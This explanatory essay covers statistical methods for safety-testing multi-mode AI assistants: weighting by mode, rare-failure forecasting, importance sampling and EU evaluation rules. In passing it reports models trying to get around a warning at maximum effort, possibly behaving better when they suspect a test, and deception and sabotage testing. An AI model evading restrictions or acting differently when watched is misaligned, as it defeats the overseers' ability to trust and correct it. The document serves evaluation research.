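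Astra might still have behaved better because it suspected a test more often. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes the explanation less likely, though the check can't account for suspicions that didn't appear in the models' reasoning. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, whose work and permissions may differ greatly from its customers', so OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use.

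### The fast default is missing

The ChatGPT study covered only Thinking models. Williams and colleagues also left out Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, OpenAI employees' conversations, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. This excludes, for example, uploading a contract to a company account or discussing something private in a temporary chat. Their prompts were representative of the conversations that remained, and they say the results apply best to that kind of use.

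OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the model that became ChatGPT's fast default in May 2026, and it contains no forecast based on representative conversations. OpenAI tested for forbidden content with difficult prompts, and 29.7% of the model's replies broke the rules on gore, up from 13.3% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that these error rates are not representative of average traffic, so they show that the model got worse on hard cases but not how often users would see such replies.

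OpenAI released the same model at low effort but tested its cyber skills at extra-high effort. Results from the difficult prompts or from extra-high effort don't estimate how the model behaves at its default effort in ordinary use.

OpenAI has some evidence from trying its fast models online before full launch. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in the company's tests, but that a review of the online experiments found no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. It also found no online increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance for GPT-5.5 Instant, but gave no online result for gore. A live trial uses real prompts in the mode people will get, which no simulation can match, but it exposes real people to any harmful replies.

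Later forecasts still don't cover all ChatGPT use of GPT-5.6. OpenAI simulated ChatGPT use only for Sol, not for Luna, the default model for free users from August 2026. It also left out conversations with images or other media.

The method should work for a fast mode, and it should cost less because fast replies are shorter. The evaluator would have to replay conversations that fast mode had handled. The Thinking conversations contain questions that people or the router had judged to need more thought, and a fast model's error rate on those could be very different from its rate on everyday questions. To forecast the whole product, the evaluator would sample from all the traffic and generate each reply in the mode the message would get after release. That also requires forecasting how people will choose between modes, which past conversations predict poorly when the same release changes the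 menu or the default.

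## How can results from several modes be combined?

The rates for the invented three-mode assistant were assumed to be exact. A real evaluator has to estimate each mode's rate from a limited number of outputs, so chance affects every estimate. The evaluator also has to decide how many outputs to test in each mode and how much weight to give each mode in the result. A mode's share of the test need not match its weight, so a mode that produces 1% of an assistant's outputs can make up a third of the test.

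### Testing modes separately and weighting them afterwards

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides a population into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each and weights the results by the size of each group. Here the groups are modes. If mode m gives a share w(m) of all outputs, and the evaluator finds a failure rate r(m) among n(m) outputs from that mode, the estimated rate for the whole assistant is:

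R = Σ w(m) × r(m)

Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate from the true rate, is:

SE = √[ Σ w(m)² × r(m) × (1 − r(m)) / n(m) ]

With reasonably large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth.

The sample size n(m) affects the standard error, but it doesn't appear in the formula for R. An evaluator can therefore test max mode far more often than people use it without giving it more influence on the average. If an evaluator tested the three modes equally and pooled the outputs without weighting them, the rate of false answers would come out as (8% + 3% + 2%) / 3 = 4.3%, when the true rate is 7.49%. Weighting corrects this by making each fast output count 90 times as much as each max output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that such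 a weighted estimate is right on average however the evaluator divides the tests, as long as every stratum (here, each mode) gets at least one.

That result holds only if each mode's prompts come from its own traffic. Suppose a different assistant has two modes and gets easy and hard questions in these proportions:

| Mode and question | Share of outputs | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, easy | 85% | 5% |
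| Fast, hard | 5% | 40% |
| Thinking, easy | 2% | 3% |
| Thinking, hard | 8% | 20% |

Multiplying each share by its error rate and adding the results gives 7.9%, the error rate users experience. Running one common set of questions, 13% of them hard, through both modes and weighting the modes 90 to 10 would give 9.1%. That figure is too high because it includes fast mode's answers to hard questions that people send to thinking mode. An evaluator who can't sample each mode's traffic can get the right figure by treating each combination of mode and question type as its own stratum, but this requires knowing the share of usage in each of the four combinations.

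Errors in the shares affect some results more than others. If the three-mode assistant really gave 2% of its outputs in max mode and 89% in fast mode, its average false-answer rate would fall from 7.49% to 7.43%, and its average success rate on the dangerous task would rise from 0.29% to 0.49%. The standard error doesn't account for errors in the shares, since it measures only the effect of testing a limited number of outputs.

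The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give an evaluator less information than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. If the same prompts are used in every mode, the model will tend to fail the hard ones in all of them, and the average will be less certain than the formula implies.

### Dividing 1,000 outputs among three modes

Suppose the evaluator can generate at most 1,000 outputs each for a test of false answers and a test of the dangerous task. As before, fast, thinking and max mode produce 90%, 9% and 1% of outputs. Their false-answer rates are 8%, 3% and 2%, and their success rates on the dangerous task are 0%, 1% and 20%.

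A sample in proportion to use takes 900 outputs from fast mode, 90 from thinking mode and 10 from max mode. For false answers, the terms under the square root are:

- Fast: 0.90² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 900 = 0.0000662
- Thinking: 0.09² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 90 = 0.0000026
- Max: 0.01² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 10 = 0.0000002

They add up to 0.000069. The square root is 0.0083, so the standard error is 0.83 percentage points, nearly all of it from fast mode. Drawing 1,000 outputs at random from all traffic would give almost the same standard error.

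The same split gives max mode only 10 outputs on the dangerous task, too few to measure its success rate well. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 10) = 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points, and there is a 0.8¹⁰ = 11% chance of seeing no successes.

If the evaluator tests about 333 outputs in each mode, the standard error for max mode's dangerous-task success rate falls to √(0.20 × 0.80 / 333) = 2.2 points. But the average for false answers becomes less precise, because fast mode now gets only a third of the tests. Fast mode's term in the variance rises to 0.90² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 333 = 0.000179, and the standard error of the average rises to 1.34 points.

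The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to make the average as precise as possible. Neyman allocation tests each stratum in proportion to its share multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a failure rate is √[r(1 − r)]. For false answers this gives:

- Fast: 0.90 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.2442
- Thinking: 0.09 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.0154
- Max: 0.01 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0014

The total is 0.2609. Max mode accounts for 0.54% of it, or about 5 outputs in 1,000, while fast mode accounts for 936 and thinking mode for 59.

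| Split (fast, thinking, max) | Standard error of average false-answer rate | Standard error of max mode's dangerous-task success | Chance of no success in max mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (900, 90, 10) | 0.83 points | 12.6 points | 11% |
| Equal (333, 333, 334) | 1.34 points | 2.2 points | almost 0 |
| Neyman, for false answers (936, 59, 5) | 0.83 points | 17.9 points | 33% |
| Compromise (700, 100, 200) | 0.94 points | 2.8 points | almost 0 |

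Neyman's method improves on the proportional sample by less than a hundredth of a point here, and it makes max mode's rate even harder to measure. Allowing for cost makes that problem worse. The most precise average for a given budget comes from dividing each stratum's Neyman allocation by the square root of its price per output. If a max output cost 25 times as much as a fast one, the ratio of max to fast outputs would fall to a fifth of what it was, leaving about one max output.

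The method splits the outputs according to what the evaluator chooses to estimate. For the average success rate on the dangerous task, it would put 691 outputs in thinking mode, 309 in max mode and none in fast mode, where success never varies. If only max mode's success rate mattered, all 1,000 outputs should go in max mode. Since the dangerous task has its own test, the evaluator can use a separate split for it. A compromise is useful when one set of outputs has to serve both purposes, such as when an evaluator checks the same agent runs for everyday mistakes and serious misconduct.

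### Choosing sample sizes before the results are known

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation in each mode, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes first running the same small number of tests in every stratum to estimate the standard deviations, then using those estimates to divide the rest of the budget. In the paper, each stratum is a single question that the evaluator asks in several wordings, but the procedure works equally well for modes.

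Using estimated standard deviations to allocate further tests can go badly wrong when successes are rare. Suppose the evaluator starts with 30 attempts at the dangerous task in each mode. Thinking mode succeeds 1% of the time, so there is a 74% chance that none of its attempts succeed. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and thinking mode would get no further tests, although it accounts for nearly a third of the assistant's average success rate.

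Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.75 to every stratum's standard deviation. Their strata are groups of questions, sorted by how much a smaller model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers each question ten times. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum can get more than 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another, and the allocation stays fairly close to proportional. With 70 graded answers, the method still reduced the average squared error by up to 28% compared with picking questions at random. It saved an average of 22.9% of the grading budget for the same precision. The benchmarks all had answers that a program could check, so the savings may differ where people have to judge.

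*TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation after every observation. It uses Thompson sampling, in which a program draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acts as though that value were correct. A stratum with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so it keeps getting some tests until the evidence is firmer. This is a better safeguard than a single early estimate, but for a mode that could fail severely, a fixed minimum number of tests would be simpler to explain and check.

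### Operational profiles in telephone software

Software engineers had to deal with rare but important functions long before chatbots had modes. John Musa, who managed software at Bell Labs in the 1970s, promoted testing a program according to its operational profile. In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999), he defines the profile as a complete set of the program's functions with their probabilities of occurrence.

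His standard example is Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwarded calls to wherever a subscriber planned to be. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, divide 500 test cases among its operations. These are five of the eleven:

| Operation | Share of use | Test cases by use alone |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 21% | 105 |
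| Fax call | 17% | 85 |
| Checking part of the number database | 0.9% | 5 |
| Adding a subscriber | 0.05% | 0 |
| Recovering from hardware failure | 0.0001% | 0 |

Allocating tests by use alone would leave the recovery function untested, although its failure could cut off a great many callers. Musa and Williams correct for this by giving every operation at least one test case and critical operations extra ones. They call an operation critical if its success adds great value and its failure greatly affects human life, cost or what the system can do.

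The number of extra cases depends on how much more reliable the critical operation has to be. The target for the whole system is 100 failures per million calls, and the target for recovery from hardware failure is 0.025. Dividing the first by the second gives an "acceleration factor" of 4,000, so the operation gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

This is a clear precedent for testing a rarely used mode more than its share of use would justify. But the recovery function shouldn't count 4,000 times as much in a measurement of what callers experience. For that measurement, an evaluator has to restore the original shares, as with the equal sample of modes.

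Two test cases are also too few to confirm a target of 0.025 failures per million calls. They can show that recovery doesn't work at all, but a function that failed 77% of the time would still pass both tests about 5% of the time. Musa's method therefore needs other checks as well, such as reviews of the design and code.

Musa and Williams also show why testing by use saves effort. In their example, operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%, each has ten faults, and finding and fixing a fault takes an hour. With ten hours to spend, splitting them equally leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults, weighted by use. Splitting them nine to one leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But spending all ten hours on A would leave only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so splitting time in proportion to use isn't the best choice in this example. A proportional split makes more sense as a hedge, because faults usually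 get harder to find as testers remove the obvious ones, and the estimated shares of use may be wrong.

Musa and Williams's method also covers "variations" of a product for different environments, which are close to modes. It allocates testing time to each variation by multiplying three numbers: its share of field use, how much it differs from the base product, and how much riskier it is. A variation that shares most of its code with the base product gets less time, because tests of one cover much of the other. OpenAI relies on the same idea when it uses its thinking model's safety results for Pro. It is harder to judge how much two modes of a language model differ, because they can behave differently even with identical weights.

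Musa thought people worried too much about finding the shares of use. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he writes that engineers often don't know how much usage data the business side of their company already has, and that an imperfect profile is far better than none. He also reports that AT&T used the approach on two releases of a telephone switching system, after which customers reported a tenth as many problems and testing took half as long. Other things may have changed between the releases, so the comparison can't isolate the method's effect.

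### Making serious failures count for more

Musa's acceleration factor changes how often a tester checks something. Severity weights change how much each failure counts once it has happened. If s(k) is the weight for failures of severity k, and h(m, k) is the rate at which mode m produces them, the severity-weighted result is:

H = Σ w(m) × Σ s(k) × h(m, k)

Severity weights can reverse a ranking based on usage alone. Suppose two assistants each produce 99% of their outputs in a fast mode, where they make only minor errors, and 1% in an agent mode, where they make only severe errors.

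| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors in fast mode | 6% | 4% |
| Severe errors in agent mode | 5% | 25% |
| Usage-weighted rate of all errors | 5.99% | 4.21% |
| Score if a severe error counts 3 times | 6.09 | 4.71 |
| Score if a severe error counts 24 times | 7.14 | 9.96 |

Lower scores are better. B is better if a severe error counts the same as a minor one or three times as much, but A is better if it counts 24 times as much. Per 100 outputs, B makes 1.98 fewer minor errors than A but 0.20 more severe ones, so A becomes better when a severe error counts more than 1.98 / 0.20 = 9.9 times as much as a minor one. Publishing this break-even figure would let readers decide for themselves, and it is often easier to say whether a severe error is more than ten times as bad as a minor one than to choose an exact number.

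Researchers have used very different weights. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested medical advice on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. They weighted mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24 because the rankings of models were stable around those values. This stability means that the exact weights have little effect on which model ranks first, but it can't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

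The physicians' ratings were also uncertain. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down one level. If each physician independently recognised 80% of truly severe errors, all three would agree on only 51%, and the rest would lose two thirds of their weight. The rule keeps one alarmed reviewer from dominating a score, but it understates some real dangers.

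*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias, used milder weights: 3 for severe uses such as medicine, 2 for uses such as education and 1 for uses such as news summaries. GPT-4.1-mini was fairer than o4-mini by the plain mean of the twelve dataset scores, 56.6 to 55.5, but o4-mini led 58.5 to 57.9 with the weights. (The paper's unweighted column doesn't match the mean of the scores beside it.) Both gaps are about a point or less, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

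Those weights apply to a whole area of use, so they are easy to apply but crude. A trivial slip in a medical answer counts three times as much as a damaging one in a news summary. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the categories involve judgement and that medical translation, for example, would belong with the severe uses.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) does this more systematically for hospitals, combining the rates of several complications into one safety score. AHRQ's *PSI Composite Measures* (2024) explains that the weights reflect both how common each complication is and how much harm it does. The agency estimates harm using insurance records of what happened to patients afterwards and ratings of how bad those outcomes are from a patient's point of view. In AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), pressure ulcers get 2.8 times as much weight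 as collapsed lungs caused by treatment for how common they are, and 2.2 times as much for harm. Multiplying the two makes ulcers count 6.2 times as much. To produce weights like these, an AI evaluator would need to know what people did after reading a bad answer, which chat logs seldom show.

An evaluator can also leave the harm levels separate. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes using a reasoning model to grade unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm. It reports that a new kind of safety training made failures less frequent and the remaining ones less serious. The grades already combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm, so turning them into weights and multiplying by the likelihood of harm would count that likelihood twice.

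Severity weights have no effect on a failure that the test never produced, because any weight times zero is zero. The evaluator needs another way to account for severe harms that didn't appear.

### What zero failures can show

If the evaluator sees no failures in a mode, r(m) is 0 and the formula for the standard error also gives 0, as if the mode were certain to be safe. A more sensible estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after zero failures in n outputs.

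The rule estimates the highest true failure rate p at which a test of n independent outputs would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n, when n is large.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The proportional sample has only 10 max-mode outputs, so the exact formula is used instead. If none of the 10 succeeded, the upper limit would be 26%, which would not rule out the true success rate of 20%. If all 1,000 outputs came from max mode and none succeeded, the limit would be 0.3%.

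Even a large test can't rule out many failures once enough people use a product. Zero failures in 200,000 outputs, roughly the sample size in most of OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5 per 100,000. At a million outputs a day, that limit allows up to 15 failures a day. The evaluator would need 3 million outputs without a failure to lower it to one a day.

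Some harms warrant more than 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n, so the evaluator needs roughly one and a half times as many clean outputs as at 95% to get the same limit.

The limit is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when drug regulators use the rule, a side effect never seen in the trials can look more common than it is. If 300 patients took a drug without a particular reaction, the limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. Ranking modes by their upper limits would similarly make the least-tested modes look the most dangerous.

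The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grading model misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit applies only to the mode and kind of prompts sampled, so finding no failures in 1,000 answers to ordinary questions in fast mode gives no useful limit on the failure rate for attacks in max mode.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can miss rare failures because models choose their words partly at random. A prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if run a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use the small probabilities of harmful answers to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

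Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt in the test, the evaluator estimates the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour.
2. The evaluator converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest.
3. A straight line relates each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 10,000 or one in 100,000 should reach, which the evaluator converts back into a probability.

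A straight line in ψ means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, three quarters of its previous value. Multiplying by three quarters again gives 5.18 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (a 0.56% chance), and once more gives 3.89 for the worst in 100,000 (a 2.1% chance). The evaluator never saw a harmful answer, but can see that some prompts are getting close to producing one. The real method fits the line to ten prompts so that one odd result has less influence.

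Jones and colleagues tested this method, which fits a line through the ten highest scores, on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, against 34% for the line method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

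Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. The typical error was only about a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce harmful information more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and similar choices, but these tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not show how a model would act with real tools.

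All the forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. That is a reasonable approximation for ordinary users over a short period, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not test for such changes. They could also check their forecasts only on deployments of up to a few hundred thousand prompts, so nobody knows whether the line stays straight up to a billion.

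For an assistant with several modes, the evaluator would need a separate line for each, because effort can change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Usage shares then determine how far to extend each line. If the three-mode assistant produces a million outputs a day, 900,000 come from fast mode, 90,000 from thinking mode and 10,000 from max mode. Suppose a severe failure happens once in 10 million fast outputs, once in a million thinking outputs and once in 10,000 max outputs. The expected number of failures per day is 0.09 + 0.09 + 1 = 1.18. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.18), or about 69%. Max mode accounts for most of that risk, although it produces only 1% of the outputs.

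### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Estimating the small probability of a harmful answer to each prompt takes the most computation in such a forecast. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for how much more often it gives harmful ones.

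To make the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference while it writes. They can also blend the unsafe version with the original or switch back to the original after a few tokens. A search over these options picks the version whose estimates should vary least. For k sampled answers x, the estimated probability of harm is:

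P = (1/k) × Σ [ p(x) / q(x) ] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would write the answer, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each one. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

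Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote its most predictable reply, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Repeated sampling also changed which of two models looked safer. Importance sampling produced estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved the most samples where these were rarest.

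Small changes to a prompt could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers had another model reword the request 25 times, the worst version had a 28% chance. An evaluator who tests only one wording in each mode, however precisely, could therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude. The lowest estimates are also hard to verify, since confirming a rate of 1 in 8 million by ordinary sampling would take tens of millions of answers.

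The researchers then used part of their collection of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the rest, and the predictions fitted well. This test is easier than it sounds because the rewordings came from only 309 original requests. If the researchers split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both parts. The result doesn't show that the method can predict the response to a kind of request missing from the collection.

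The method needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude, though the developers could. It also depends on a judge that recognises harm, and on an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues tested only models without reasoning, in single-turn exchanges, and they propose extending the method to reasoning models. Long answers make this harder, because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token. If the two versions of the model differed by 1% per token in the same direction, the ratio after 5,000 tokens would be about 10²¹, and a few answers could dominate the estimate. Letting the original model take over after the first few tokens avoids most of this problem. But the unsafe start may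 then do little to bring out a failure thousands of tokens later, which is the kind an evaluator would most want to measure in max mode.

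## What do laws, standards and developers' own policies require?

The European Union's rules on testing powerful AI models cover both attackers and ordinary use, but they don't set an effort level or usage weights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has an appendix on how to run evaluations.

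Following the Code is voluntary, but providers must still meet the duties in the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code, which the European Commission released in July 2025, as a tool for complying with the Act. Providers can show compliance in other ways, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later.

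The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The drafters wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A start-up that builds a tax assistant on another company's model would normally fall outside the chapter.

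### Matching attackers and expected use

Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out something a model can do. Its first example of a technique for this is adapting "test-time compute", another name for inference compute. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios. They must also match the expected use context, for example by giving the model the same tools that customers' systems will give it.

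A provider has to meet both conditions. Suppose the criminals in a risk scenario could afford 2 million tokens per attempt, while business customers run agents with 50 million. A test capped at 2 million tokens would match the criminals' budget but not the customers', and it could miss a dangerous action that an agent takes only late in a long job.

The condition that evaluations match the context doesn't require weighting by use. It is one of the safeguards against underestimating a model, and its examples are tools and surrounding software. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work that helps evaluators measure the "full range" of a model's capabilities and propensities. An average over users would hide part of that range, so a provider could satisfy Appendix 3.2 without knowing what share of outputs comes from each mode.

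The definition includes propensities, so testing only at maximum effort may not be enough. The worst setting can differ between kinds of harm, as it did for GPT-oss-20b.

The Code sets no figure for what misuse actors can spend in an evaluation, but an evaluator could borrow its description of one group of attackers from whom providers must protect a model's weights: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, $1 million would buy at least 200 attempts of 100 million tokens each. If an attack worked on average once in 200 independent attempts, the group would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluation that matches such a group would therefore need to allow for many attempts as well as long ones.

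Appendix 3.1 also requires external validity, meaning that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. If the test ran at max effort and most customers use medium, effort would be an obvious difference to document.

### Whether a mode counts as a version

In most of the Code, "model" covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. If each mode is a version, a provider has to consider both its strongest paid mode and its free default.

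It is unclear whether a mode counts as a version. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of versions: models fine-tuned for different purposes, models with different tools and models with different safeguards. Raising the effort setting changes none of these features. But the list is only illustrative, and one of the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, states that risk assessment should include the computing resources available during inference. Ignoring a much stronger mode just because it uses the same weights would be hard to reconcile with that recital.

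Whether a best-effort mode counts as a separate model version affects exemptions from external evaluation. A provider can skip this evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost seven points higher than GPT-5.5 on biochemistry, so it might not have qualified for the exemption if it were a separate version. If Pro is only another way to run GPT-5.5, the provider doesn't have to apply the condition.

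### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires providers to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities, propensities and effects once it is on the market. A provider with its own product, such as ChatGPT, must monitor the model as part of that product. Suggested methods include user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Log analysis could also show each mode's share of use, but the measure doesn't require providers to calculate it.

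Unless the exemption applies, the same measure requires providers to give enough independent researchers free access to the version on the market that is most capable in terms of the risk in question, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards.

Providers must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they choose and justify in advance. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these by factors such as time, user access and inference compute. A provider could therefore make the launch of a longer-thinking mode a trigger, even if the model's weights stay the same.

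Fuller evaluations need time and computation. Appendix 3.4 requires a budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the test was so short. The short test doesn't establish a breach of the Code, since the 20 days are an example and other teams tested Astra too. But three days leave little time to compare several effort settings on long tasks.

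### What the AI Office receives

Before releasing a model, a provider that follows the Code sends a report to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these duties. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. It must also explain how evaluators drew out the model's capabilities and how the scores compare across versions and "across the evaluation settings". A provider that tested several effort levels would struggle to justify reporting only one.

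Samwald and colleagues also require at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can help the office check whether a test measures what the provider claims, but they would reveal little about a mixture of modes. If 10% of the runs used max effort, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples did. The office can ask for a larger sample.

The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. That comparison would help separate what a model can do from what an ordinary customer can get it to do. It would not show how often customers encounter everyday errors, because the chapter covers only systemic risks. A model's tendency to invent facts is listed as a possible source of systemic risk, but a provider could meet these reporting duties without estimating how many wrong answers its free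 users get.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets its levels by what a model can do, regardless of how many customers ask for it. The case for best-effort testing relies on the same kind of reasoning. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In biology, the High level covers meaningful help for novices, and the Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

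Best-effort testing matters most when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement, but some of the tests it relied on could have been more demanding.

In one test, Astra had to improve a small language model within five hours, although the full version allows ten. In another, OpenAI produced strong reference solutions using software that applies extra computation to machine-learning problems, then scored solutions produced without that software. This is a reasonable way to compare models with less computation, but it could understate what a researcher with the software could get from Astra.

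OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. Skipping them was justified only if GPT-6 Luna performed near its best on the High-level tests. The older GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the Rails tickets at medium effort and 27% at max effort, so a screening test run at too low an effort could make a small model look much weaker than it is.

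Other organisations have begun to use the EU's wording to judge developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies, three of them Chinese, with Appendix 3.2. It records flexible token limits in cyber tests and results based on five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both practices use more computation, but a developer can adopt them without testing every mode that customers can select.

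### Effort settings in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's system card for Astra, published in September 2026, lists different effort settings for different tests. This table covers the card's text, not its charts.

| Group of tests | Effort setting named | Results or comparisons for several settings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | None | No |
| Jailbreaks | None | No, but results vary by number of attempts |
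| Factual errors | Very low settings, among others | Yes |
| Health questions | None | No |
| Obeying restrictions and honesty about work | Maximum | No |
| Workplace tasks | None | No, but results with and without a confirmation policy |
| Apollo's check for evaluation awareness | Extra-high and max | Yes |
| Whether monitors can detect misbehaviour | Several, including medium | Yes |
| Cyber benchmarks | Lowest tested and maximum | Partly, with some results by token count |
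| Expert-led cyberattacks | Ultra | No |
| Biology | None | No |
| AI self-improvement | None | No |

None of these descriptions identifies the default effort setting. OpenAI had written in August that it ran disallowed-content tests at the lowest settings it deploys. It may have done the same for Astra's harmful-request tests, but the written account doesn't confirm this.

The restriction and honesty results apply to maximum effort, a rarely used mode. In that mode, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These figures are useful for judging an agent set to work as hard as possible, but they don't show whether Astra tries this as often at medium effort.

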